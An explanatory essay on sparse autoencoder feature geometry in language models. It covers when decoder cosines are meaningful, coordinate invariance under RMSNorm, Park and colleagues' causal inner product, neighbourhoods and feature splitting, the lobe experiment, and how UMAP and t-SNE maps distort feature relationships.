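However, a decoder direction doesn't show whether its latent ever fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE can learn a decoder column that points in exactly the right direction while the matching encoder row almost never produces an activation large enough to make the TopK. It would therefore be wrong to say that a concept is "in" an SAE just because a column points in its direction.

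The decoder cosine is the better default for asking what latents contribute, provided that you first discard latents that never fire.

### Are the angles an accident of the coordinates?

The vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. Stretching the second axis tenfold turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular and so have a cosine of 0. If the stretch were a change of units with no effect on what the model does, neither cosine would be more correct.

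Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that in some simple linear models you can rescale the embedding's dimensions without changing any prediction, which makes the cosines arbitrary. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) extends the argument to every invertible linear change of coordinates and recommends quantities that no such change affects. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from how the embeddings are trained, because they can't be rescaled this way if training keeps their length at 1.

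An SAE's reconstruction error ties it to particular coordinates. The requirement that its decoder columns have length 1 does not, because after stretching the space you can rescale each column to length 1 and adjust its feature's activation to compensate. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out what happens when a matrix A transforms the model's activations. Replacing the decoder D with AD and the encoder E with EA⁻¹, and adjusting the biases if the origin moves, leaves every feature activation the same. But the error changes from x − x̂ to A(x − x̂), and its length stays the same for every possible error only if A is a rotation or a reflection. An SAE trained on stretched activations would therefore weight errors differently and would probably learn different directions.

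The model has coordinates that it can't freely stretch either. Most recent transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, give the usual formula, RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · (x / ‖x‖) ⊙ g

Here g is a vector of learned gains, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. You can fold the gains into the matrix that reads the result, which leaves only the division by length. Now multiply everything that the model writes to the stream by A, and have each layer undo this by applying A⁻¹ after the normalisation. The layer reads

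A⁻¹(√d · Ax / ‖Ax‖) = √d · x / ‖Ax‖

instead of √d · x / ‖x‖. The two agree for every x only if A preserves all lengths. (If A multiplies all lengths by the same number, the reading matrices can absorb it.) Rotations, reflections and uniform scalings are the only maps that qualify, and all of them preserve cosines.

The tenfold stretch doesn't qualify because it changes the lengths of some vectors and not others. The vector (1, 0) keeps its length of 1, but (1, 1) goes from length 1.41 to 10.05, so the layer would receive it at about a seventh of its proper strength. No fixed matrix can correct the second vector without distorting the first. The objection that angles are arbitrary therefore fails in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm.

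In some other parts of a model, you can change the angles between vectors without affecting what the model does. GPT-2 uses an older formula, LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the coordinates. This deletes the component of x along (1, 1, …, 1), so you could stretch that one direction without affecting the model. Removing that component from the decoder columns before comparing them solves the problem. Attention layers allow far more such changes. They compare vectors called queries and keys by dot product, and Yao and colleagues show that you can apply any invertible matrix to the queries if you apply its inverse transpose to the keys. Rotary position encoding, which many recent models use, narrows the choice but still permits changes that alter angles. Cosines between keys therefore describe one saved set of weights, and drawing a broader conclusion from them requires showing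 that they are stable across training runs.

Stretching the space also changes encoder and decoder vectors in opposite ways, because the encoder reads from the space and the decoder writes to it. If both vectors are (1, 0.1), stretching the second coordinate tenfold turns the decoder vector into (1, 1) and the encoder vector into (1, 0.01), and their cosine falls from 1 to 0.71. A figure for encoder-decoder agreement, such as 0.57, is therefore meaningful only if the coordinates are fixed up to rotation and uniform scaling.

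### The causal inner product

After the last normalisation, a language model compares the final vector for the context, λ(x), with an unembedding vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, observe that the probabilities stay the same if you replace γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β and λ(x) with A⁻ᵀλ(x), where A is any invertible matrix, A⁻ᵀ is its inverse transpose and β is any constant vector. The matrices cancel in the dot product, and β adds the same amount to every word's score. There is no normalisation between the two vectors to rule out a stretch, so A can change the angles between vectors. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it can't determine which angles are right.

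Park and colleagues choose an inner product (a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles) based on the meanings of concepts. They call two concepts causally separable if you can vary each freely without changing the other. English-to-French and male-to-female are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't, because you can't change one word from English to both French and Russian at once. A causal inner product makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular.

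Finding enough concepts to pin this down directly would be impractical. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept says nothing about the value of a separable one. This leads to a family of possible inner products, and they pick the simplest:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which measures their spread in each direction. The researchers say they have no principle for preferring this member of the family to the others. Using this member amounts to whitening the space, which means stretching it until the vocabulary has the same spread in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products. If the vocabulary has a spread of 1 along the first axis and 0.1 along the second, whitening stretches the second axis tenfold. The cosine between (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) then goes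 from 0.98 to 0, as before, but this time the vocabulary's spread determines the stretch.

To test the idea, Park and colleagues estimated directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B from pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Most pairs of concepts were close to perpendicular under the new inner product. Most of the exceptions were between related concepts, such as two verb forms or two language pairs. The researchers also used the inner product to convert each concept's word direction into a vector they could add to the model's representation of the context. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" changed the model's top prediction from "king" to "queen" but did not change the relative probabilities of "King" and "king".

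The near-perpendicular pairs are weaker evidence than they look. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* finds the same orthogonality practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't occur. This is because whitening spreads the vocabulary equally across all 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B, so directions estimated from unrelated sets of words should have cosines of around 0.016 in size whatever the words mean. The overlaps between related concepts and the "queen" experiment are more informative because whitening alone doesn't explain them.

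Later researchers have kept using the method. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to put contexts and words into a shared space. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on the unembedding vectors themselves learned no meaningful features without whitening. This is a practical reason to whiten, though the evidence comes from reading examples and applies to word vectors. Next-word predictions can't be used to decide whether to whiten, because *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* shows that whitening leaves them unchanged once you refit the unembedding.

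Park and colleagues say they don't address intermediate layers, which most SAEs read from. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that their method also needs concepts with two values that single-token word pairs can express. Many SAE latents don't represent concepts of that kind. You can still whiten a middle layer using the covariance of its activations, but the result is a new measurement with its own bias. Whitening magnifies a direction with a hundredth of the typical spread a hundredfold, including any noise in it.

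### Do later layers weigh all directions equally?

RMSNorm fixes the angles in the residual stream, but it doesn't make later layers equally sensitive to every direction. Suppose a layer's reading matrix W multiplies the second coordinate by ten. W maps (1, 0.1) to (1, 1) and (1, −0.1) to (1, −1), so two vectors that are nearly parallel in the stream become perpendicular when the layer reads them. This is the same tenfold stretch, but now it happens inside the model, so no choice of coordinates can remove it.

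Later layers respond far more to direction than to length. When Naihin and Stambler swapped the directions of activations between random pairs of tokens, the output probabilities changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths. They also trained SAEs with a learned exponent that sets how strongly the encoder depends on the input's length, where 0 means angle alone and 1 means the usual dot product. On Qwen3-8B, the learned exponent was 0.26. The best single latent for each of eight text-classification tasks was right 81% of the time on average, up from 67% for a standard SAE, although sentiment was an exception. These results are a good reason to measure angles, but they don't show that a 10-degree difference matters equally in every direction.

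If you know which layer you care about, you can weight the comparison by its reading matrix, using aᵀWᵀWb in place of a · b. The trouble is that each layer has its own W, so this gives a different similarity for every reader. Yao and colleagues derive a more refined version for attention keys:

distance² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂)

Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries q that occur, and the squared distance is the average squared change in the attention score when k₂ replaces k₁. If every query points along the first axis, two keys that differ only in their second coordinate have a distance of zero, however large their Euclidean distance. Unlike the cosine between keys, this distance doesn't change under any change of coordinates that preserves the attention scores. But computing it requires running the model to collect queries. A similar measure for whole latents is close to causal similarity,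 which compares the effects of removing each latent.

### Removing a shared mean direction

One direction in the residual stream gets less weight for a reason that doesn't depend on any particular layer. Let u be the activation x divided by its length, and add a small vector δ to x. With the gains folded into the next matrix, the output of RMSNorm changes by approximately

√d · (δ − (δ · u)u) / ‖x‖

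The subtraction removes the part of δ that lies along x, since that part only makes x longer or shorter. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that transformer activations cluster around a dominant mean direction. To the extent that they do, u is similar for most tokens, and what a latent adds along the mean has little effect on the next layer. Two latents whose directions agree only along the mean have a positive cosine, but their effects on the next layer have little in common.

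Subtracting (d · μ)μ from each decoder column d, where μ is a unit vector along the mean activation, removes the column's component in that direction. The result is then scaled back to length 1. For example, the columns (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.36. If μ is the first axis, their cosine after removal is 0.

One can check whether a dictionary's latents share a component by averaging the decoder columns and measuring the length r of the result. The average cosine between latents is about r². In a random dictionary of 16,384 latents, r would be about 0.008. If r were 0.3, two typical latents would have a cosine of about 0.09, higher than a latent's cosine with the nearest of 16,000 random neighbours in Gemma 2 2B.

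Subtracting the mean from the activations only moves the origin, which the SAE's biases can absorb, so the decoder columns and their cosines needn't change. The cosines between activations do change. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but after you subtract their mean, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. Subtracting the average of any two decoder columns also makes them point in opposite directions, whatever they represent. The mean should therefore come from the activations or the whole dictionary, not from the few latents being compared.

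## Do features with similar directions have similar meanings?

Features with similar directions often have related meanings, but the evidence is much stronger for large groups than for individual pairs. Features for code and mathematics, for instance, tend to point in different directions from features for ordinary English. A feature's nearest neighbour may share its meaning or only its topic, and sometimes the neighbour never fires.

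### Neighbourhoods and feature splitting

The first evidence came from reading the descriptions of neighboring features. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a one-layer transformer. An SAE with 512 latents had one feature for base64, a way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An SAE with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. This is feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. On a map of all three dictionaries, the base64 features formed one cluster and the Arabic script features formed another.

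Of the three base64 features, one fired mainly on letters, another fired mainly on digits, and the third responded to base64 that decodes to readable text. Features could merge as well as split between a small dictionary and a larger one, so the splits didn't form a simple tree.

Templeton and colleagues also found that nearby latents had related meanings in Claude 3 Sonnet. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are both in San Francisco, were close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. Anthropic also listed nearby latents for the Golden State Warriors basketball team and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in the city. A San Francisco latent in the SAE with 1 million latents split into two in the 4-million SAE and eleven in the 34-million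 SAE. The larger SAEs also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart nearby in the smallest, so a larger SAE can add topics as well as divide existing ones.

Some neighbours are harder to interpret. Around a latent for immunology, the researchers found groups for immune deficiency, particular diseases and vaccines, but also a group for legal and social immunity, well apart from the others. Legal immunity and immunity to measles share a word and perhaps an abstract idea of protection, but few people would say they mean the same thing.

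These examples show that meaningful neighbourhoods exist, but not how common they are. The researchers chose which features to look at, and they knew the neighbours were close before reading the descriptions, which makes it easy to find a connection between almost any two topics.

The closeness of split features also has more than one explanation. Bricken and colleagues suspected that the language model itself has many similar features packed tightly together, and that a small dictionary summarises them. Another possibility is that the SAE builds mixtures. Suppose the model has perpendicular directions a for San Francisco, b for bridges and c for museums, all of length 1. An SAE might use one latent for San Francisco bridges and another for San Francisco museums:

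(a + b)/√2 and (a + c)/√2

Their cosine is (a · a)/2 = 0.5, because both contain a. The two latents are close even though the SAE made them by combining three unrelated features of the model. A high cosine fits both explanations equally well. Splitting also doesn't always produce meaningful features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes "over-splitting", in which a two-valued feature splits into many smaller ones with no clear interpretation.

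### Thirty-six threats to humanity

Zhengfu He and colleagues compared features with similar directions across three SAEs for layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. They started from a feature for historical events that harmed humanity, then took the six features closest to it in direction from each of two SAEs with about 32,000 latents, and the 24 closest from an SAE with about 128,000. GPT-4o described each of the 36 features from the texts that activated it most. All of them concerned wars, pandemics, natural disasters or other harmful events, and they formed smaller groups, including one for large wars. The largest SAE also had a feature just for Brexit, whose closest match in the smaller SAEs was a general feature for historical movements.

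He et al. warn that cosine similarity is "not a direct measure" of similarity in meaning. They needed the features' descriptions to show that the features shared a theme, because cosine similarity alone was not enough.

The lowest cosine between any two of the 36 features was 0.28, whereas the highest between any two random directions was about 0.1. However, random directions are too weak a baseline, because He and colleagues chose the 36 features for being close to the same feature. Two features that each have a cosine of 0.53 with that feature will have a cosine of 0.53 × 0.53 ≈ 0.28 with each other, even if the rest of their directions are unrelated. A cosine of 0.28 is an angle of 74 degrees, so features on the same broad theme can still point in quite different directions.

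### The lobe experiment

A stronger test is to group the features without looking at their directions, then check whether the groups have a geometry. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Geometry of Concepts* with about 16,000 features from a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of text, through the model. They took up to 1,024 tokens from each document and divided them into blocks of 256. They counted two features as occurring together if both had an activation above 1 somewhere in the same block, even on different tokens.

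The raw counts aren't a good measure of association, because two very common features will share many blocks by chance. Li and colleagues tried five ways of correcting for this, and the phi coefficient worked best:

φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(a(N − a)b(N − b))

Here n₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, n₀₀ the number with neither, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers with only the first or only the second. Out of N blocks, the first feature appears in a and the second in b. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks and each feature appears in 100. Unrelated features would share about 10 blocks, which gives a φ of about 0. If the two features share 50 blocks, φ is 0.44.

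One of the alternatives, the simple matching coefficient, is the share of blocks in which the two features are both present or both absent. Two features that each appear in 10 of the 1,000 blocks, and never in the same one, would score 0.98 because 980 blocks contain neither. Their φ of −0.01 describes the relationship much better.

Li and colleagues next divided the features into a chosen number of groups using spectral clustering, which puts strongly associated items together. They called these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five measures of association.

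At this point the researchers had used no information about directions. They compared the lobes with the geometry in two ways:

1. They clustered the same features again, this time by the cosines between their decoder directions. They then measured how well the two sets of groups agreed, using adjusted mutual information, a score of 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.
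2. They trained a simple classifier, logistic regression, to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction. They trained it on 80% of the features and tested it on the other 20%. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the average for random directions.

Neither result is plausibly due to chance. Features that occur in the same passages tend to have similar directions, at least when the groups are this large.

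### Why this doesn't settle individual pairs

A number like 954 depends on both the number of features and the strength of the pattern. For example, suppose 16,384 features are split into two equal groups by co-occurrence, and separately into two equal groups by angle. If the groupings were unrelated, they would agree on about half the features, with a standard deviation of 64 features, or 0.4%. Agreement on 55% would therefore be about 13 standard deviations above chance, even though the groupings would still disagree on 45% of the features.

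Mutual information produces even larger numbers because its chance values are so close to zero. In the same example, agreement on about 64% of the features would be enough to produce a result of 954 standard deviations. Li and colleagues tried several numbers of groups, so 64% isn't an estimate of how well their groups agreed, but the example shows that a result can be extremely significant and still have many exceptions.

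The lobes are also so large that sharing one is only weak evidence that two features have similar meanings. If there are two lobes of equal size, two features picked at random will be in the same one half the time. A feature for Python loops and a feature for integrals could both belong to the code and mathematics lobe without having much else in common.

Features in the same lobe need not have similar directions either. As with a shared mean direction, features that each have a cosine of 0.3 with a common direction may have cosines of only about 0.09 with one another. A classifier could still use the common direction to predict a feature's lobe with good accuracy.

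In another comparison, more relevant to pairs, Li and colleagues calculated φ between each feature and its closest neighbours by cosine, and between each feature and a random one. φ tended to be higher for closer neighbours, although the pattern was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12. This is good evidence that neighbours are more likely than random pairs to occur in the same passages, but it doesn't show that they mean the same thing, since words like "doctor" and "hospital" also occur together despite having different meanings.

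To test meaning directly, you could mix neighbouring pairs with random ones and have people rate how closely the two descriptions in each pair are related, without showing them the cosines. The proportion of neighbouring pairs with high ratings would be more useful than a result given in standard deviations.

### How close are nearest neighbours?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured the cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in several Gemma Scope SAEs, again at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They were checking whether an SAE might cover a continuously varying concept with many nearly identical latents instead of learning rarer features. If so, many latents should have a neighbour with a cosine close to 1.

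Michaud and colleagues found that the cosines were well above those for random directions, but few were extremely high. In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. They examined these pairs in an SAE with about 262,000 latents. In every case the neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in more than 250 million tokens.

The highest cosines in that SAE therefore paired a working latent with one that had no observable meaning. Many of the working latents fired on single digits or single letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether the SAE had begun to cover some continuous concept with closely spaced latents, and whether training then killed the ones that came too close together. They aren't confident in any explanation.

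The distribution can be very different in other SAEs. In one that Michaud and colleagues trained on Inception-v1, an image-recognition network, a meaningful fraction of the 7,680 latents had a very high cosine similarity to another latent. These might be duplicates, since that SAE's sparsity penalty, like the one Templeton and colleagues used, doesn't favour merging identical latents.

This is another reason to remove dead latents before looking for related features, and to check the closest pairs with extra care. A cosine of 0.97 can indicate a training artefact or a duplicate, while a pair at 0.5 may have an interesting relationship.

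### Do opposite meanings have opposite directions?

If features with similar directions have similar meanings, features with opposite directions might have opposite meanings. A study of antonyms tested this on Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B. It used machine-written feature descriptions to find 20 pairs of features with opposite meanings at each layer, and compared their cosine similarities with those of 20 random pairs. When several features matched a concept, it compared every combination.

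The antonyms didn't point in opposite directions. Their average cosine was close to the average for random pairs, in both the encoder and the decoder. A few pairs had unusually high or low cosines, but there was no consistent pattern.

The study also searched the whole decoder for the most extreme pairs, and these mostly made little sense:

| Layer | Cosine | First description | Second description |
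|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | Weather and outdoor conditions | Scientific terminology and data analysis |
| 10 | −0.99 | "Great" in phrases or titles | Questions and conversions about measurements |
| 20 | 0.83 | The word "the" | Repeated uses of "the" |
| 20 | −0.99 | The beginning of a text | Technical and programming terms |

Only the two features for "the" are obviously related. This doesn't show that cosines carry no meaning, because extreme pairs aren't typical. Some could include dead latents, as did the closest pairs that Michaud and colleagues examined, and some of the descriptions may be wrong. The antonym comparison is also small and depends on the same descriptions.

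There is also a reason not to expect features for antonyms to have opposite directions. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress 12 artificial features into fewer dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions and a ReLU, the autoencoders placed the features in opposite pairs. When one feature in a pair is active, the other gets a negative score, which the ReLU turns into zero. This arrangement saves space if the two features are rarely active together. The features for "great" and for a question about measurements could be such a pair, whereas a text about temperature may well mention both hot and cold.

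In a small steering test, the antonym study added or subtracted the decoder directions of a "happy" latent and a "sad" latent while Gemma answered "How are you?" Adding the "sad" direction made 8 of 20 answers sadder. Subtracting the "happy" direction made only 2 sadder and left 15 unchanged. Twenty answers are too few for precise estimates, but the result fits the cosines, which show that the "sad" direction isn't the opposite of the "happy" direction.

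### Decoder clusters and token types

In *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026), Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles compared grouping features by decoder cosine with two other methods. They took 2,048 features from an SAE at layer 6 of GPT-2 small and ran the model on about 79,000 tokens of artificial text, which included code, web addresses, emails and several languages. For each feature, they collected the 30 tokens that appeared most often near its strong activations, then labelled the feature symbolic, alphabetic, numeric or mixed according to the characters in those tokens.

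They then divided the features into ten clusters using each method. The first compared the features' decoder directions by cosine similarity, and the second compared how often each token appeared near the feature. The third drew a graph for each feature, with lines joining tokens that appeared near each other, and compared the patterns of connections. They scored the clusters by purity, the share of features whose label matches the most common label in their cluster.

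| Clusters based on | Overall purity | Purity of alphabetic clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | No such cluster |
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The decoder's purity of 0.754 is probably the lowest score that any method could have got. If 75 out of 100 features are symbolic and every cluster has a symbolic majority, the purity is 0.75 however the features are grouped, even if all 100 are in one cluster. None of the decoder clusters was alphabetic. When the researchers removed the lines from the token graphs, that method lost its alphabetic cluster too, and its purity fell to the same 0.754. Most likely, about 75.4% of the features were symbolic and the decoder clusters carried almost no information about the labels.

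Decoder cosine did poorly on this test, but the test has little to do with meaning. "Paris" and "purple" get the same label because both consist of letters, and a formula and a list of prices could both count as symbolic. Token counts also had a built-in advantage, because the researchers derived the labels from the same tokens. The lobe experiment clearly showed that directions reflect the kind of text in which features occur. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues also caution that they tested one layer of one small model on artificial text.

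### Why should angles carry meaning at all?

The superposition hypothesis doesn't obviously predict that features with similar directions will have similar meanings. If directions overlap only because there isn't room for all of them to be perpendicular, it shouldn't matter whether the feature for Monday overlaps slightly with the feature for Tuesday or the feature for volcanoes.

Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argues that the hypothesis is incomplete. The argument starts with a perfect list of a model's features, with a clear description of each and of when it fires. With this list, you could build a copy of the activation space in which the same features fire on the same inputs, but their directions are chosen at random and kept nearly perpendicular. If the superposition hypothesis were complete, the copy should be as good as the original.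 Mendel argues that it would be less useful to the model, because the placement of the directions contains information that the list leaves out. Copying the decoder matrix would reproduce that placement but not explain it.

Mendel's evidence is that feature directions are organised. Maps of features have recognisable regions, the features that result from a split stay close together, and the days of the week lie on a circle in order. If the features' descriptions captured everything important, a map of their directions should look random.

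It is less clear how common this structure is. Mendel suspects that researchers have found circles because circles are easy to see, and that other kinds of structure are common. In the comments on Mendel's post, a co-author of the paper that reported the circles says the team looked at plots of 500 clusters of features from GPT-2 small and about 2,000 from Mistral 7B, and most had no obviously interesting structure. In Mistral, only the days of the week and the months of the year clearly did. The co-author adds that the method may have missed some structure. A cluster can also share a topic without forming a striking shape, so these results are stronger evidence against Mendel's suspicion than against the claim that features with similar directions have similar meanings.

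Mendel also raises a possible answer to the main argument, namely that the correlations between features might determine all the structure that matters. Adam Scherlis, who reviewed the post, agrees that simple superposition can't account for meaningful cosines. But Scherlis objects that allowing correlations is "giving the entire game away", because a full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves.

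"Correlation" can mean the cosine between two features' directions or how often the features fire together. The cosines, which make up the Gram matrix, determine how the directions are arranged relative to each other, but they don't explain why the directions are arranged that way. Firing patterns could explain it because they come from the text, but only if training gives similar directions to features that fire together.

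### How correlated features could end up close together

Prieto and colleagues show how this can happen in a small model. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a large set of Wikipedia articles, and trained an autoencoder to compress this list and then recover it. Every word has a direction w, and the autoencoder's estimate of whether word i is present is

ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

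Here f is 1 if a word is present and 0 if it is absent, b is a bias, and the sum covers all the other words. In the simple account of superposition, that sum is only harmful interference.

Interference can help when words occur together. Suppose that "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.7, that its dot product with "December" is 0.3, and that the bias is zero. If a passage contains both words and no other relevant ones, the estimate for "Christmas" is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, which is correct. If only "Christmas" appears, the estimate is 0.7 instead of 1, and if only "December" appears, it is 0.3 instead of 0. These errors become rarer as the two words appear together more often.

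This arrangement also allows shorter vectors. If the model stores 10,000 words separately and relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each vector must have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. If the model instead uses the main patterns of co-occurrence to fill 200 dimensions, the squared lengths add up to only about 200. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, therefore favours the second solution.

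The results fit this explanation. With 200 dimensions, words formed distinct clusters such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, where there was less need for words to share space, but they returned when the researchers added weight decay.

Superposition can therefore produce meaningful neighbourhoods if the features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues' account can also explain the lobe experiment, since features that fire in the same passages should have similar directions. But their autoencoder only has to recover a list of words, not predict text as a language model does, so correlations may explain only part of the geometry in a real model. They propose another explanation for structure that appears without correlations.

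Bricken and colleagues had also suggested that features may be close because they have similar effects on the model's output. For example, several features might fire on full stops in different contexts, and all of them should make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter. Such features could have similar directions even if they never fired on the same token.

Neither cause requires neighbouring features to mean the same thing. "December" and "Christmas" are close in the word model because one is evidence for the other. Antonyms often share a context, as heat and cold do in texts about temperature, but their cosines weren't clearly positive on average, which suggests that shared context isn't enough to make directions similar.

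## How are features arranged into maps and clusters?

Researchers arrange features by linking each latent to the ones with the most similar decoder directions, then drawing the resulting network or dividing it into groups. Choices at every step affect the result, which can look more orderly than the dictionary is.

### From directions to a graph

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the SAE on a large sample of text and drop the latents that never fire.
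2. Scale the remaining decoder columns to length 1.
3. For each latent, find the k others with the highest cosines, where k might be 15 or 50.
4. Join each latent to those neighbours. The result is a graph, meaning a set of points with links between them.
5. Draw the graph in two dimensions or split it into clusters.

The first step matters because a dead latent can be the closest neighbour of a working one, as Michaud and colleagues found in Gemma Scope. If you only want to know what is near one latent, you can stop after the third step. A list of neighbours with their cosines introduces no distortion, but it covers only a tiny part of the dictionary.

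Nearest neighbours aren't always mutual. If three directions lie in a plane at 0, 30 and 40 degrees, the first one's nearest neighbour is the second, but the second one's nearest neighbour is the third. You can link two latents if either is among the other's nearest neighbours, which leaves no latent isolated. If you require the relation to be mutual, you get fewer and more reliable links.

Another option is to link every pair of latents whose directions reach a fixed cosine similarity. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) did this for an SAE on the language model Mistral-7B, with a threshold of 0.5, and treated any set of latents joined by a chain of links as a cluster. Such a chain can join latents with very different directions. For example, four directions in a plane at 0, 60, 120 and 180 degrees have a cosine of 0.5 between each one and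 the next, so they form one cluster even though the first and last are opposites.

The paper then counted how many dimensions it took to capture 80% of the variance within each cluster of more than three latents. The median cluster had 1.67 times as many latents as dimensions in Mistral-7B and 2.18 times as many in GPT-2, where the paper used a different clustering method. Those ratios suggest that the latents share a smaller space, but they should be compared with a baseline above 1. Ten perpendicular directions with no shared structure would have a ratio of 1.25, because they vary equally in nine dimensions once you subtract their mean, and eight of those are enough to capture 80% of the variance.

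Features can be linked by their joint activity instead of their directions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) linked the 1% of feature pairs in which one feature's firing was most informative about the other's, and found 814 clusters of at least four features. The resulting graph may differ from one based on the angles between feature directions.

### How UMAP and t-SNE draw a map

The most common way to draw the graph is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection), which McInnes and Healy (2018), in *UMAP*, introduced as an alternative to an older method, t-SNE. UMAP first builds a weighted graph of nearest neighbours, then looks for a flat layout that would produce similar weights, as *An Analytical Survey on Recent Trends in High Dimensional Data Visualization* (2021) explains. The weight of the link from latent i to its neighbour j is

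wᵢⱼ = exp(−(distance(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and UMAP chooses σᵢ so that each latent's outgoing weights add up to the same total. A latent's nearest neighbour therefore always gets a weight of 1, whether their cosine is 0.9 or 0.2. If the link between two latents has weight a in one direction and b in the other, UMAP combines them into a + b − ab.

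In the layout, each pair gets a second weight v, which is near 1 for points close together and near 0 for points far apart. UMAP moves the points to reduce the total cross-entropy, in which each pair contributes

w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v))

The first term penalises separating true neighbours, and the second penalises placing unrelated latents close together. For example, a pair with w = 0 and v = 0.9 has a penalty of about 2.3. There are too many unrelated pairs to check them all, so UMAP applies the second term to a random sample.

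t-SNE converts distances into probabilities instead, p in the original space and q on the map, and minimises the sum of p log(p/q) over all pairs. If two latents are far apart in the original space, their p is nearly zero, so drawing them side by side adds almost nothing to the sum directly. The penalty is indirect: all the q values must add up to 1, so false neighbours leave less for the real ones. The main setting, perplexity, is roughly the number of neighbours that each point takes into account.

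UMAP has a similar setting for the number of neighbours. Low values tend to break the map into many small islands, which higher values tend to join. Its minimum distance setting controls how tightly it may pack points. A compact island can therefore result from a setting rather than from unusually similar features.

The measure of similarity may also matter. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) studied an early layer of the image-recognition network Inception-v1, where several features may detect the same shape at different angles. Gorton trained a dictionary on rotated and reflected versions of each image, then compared two features by their highest cosine over all those rotations and reflections. The resulting UMAP map showed clear families, such as one for divots and corners. The families were much harder to tell apart on a map of an ordinary SAE made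 with ordinary cosines. However, Gorton changed both the dictionary and the measure, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the families clearer.

### What a map distorts

No flat map can accurately show all the distances between the features in a dictionary. Four mutually perpendicular unit vectors are all 1.41 apart, but at most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another. If you put the four at the corners of a square, the diagonal pairs are 41% further apart than the adjacent pairs. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream can have 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and a flat map has to put some of them much closer together than others.

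The gaps between islands are especially hard to interpret. Once two groups have no links between them, UMAP only pushes them apart, and it pushes just as hard whether their true cosine is 0.2 or −0.2. Their final distance depends largely on their starting positions in the layout. An island's area is unreliable too, because UMAP rescales distances around each latent, so a tight group and a loose one can look the same. Hussein and colleagues used a language model to name the clusters on their map of 16,384 features. Counting the features in the relevant clusters would be a better way to find out how much of that dictionary concerns programming than comparing areas.

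UMAP can also produce false structure and too many clusters when people use it carelessly, as *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) warns.

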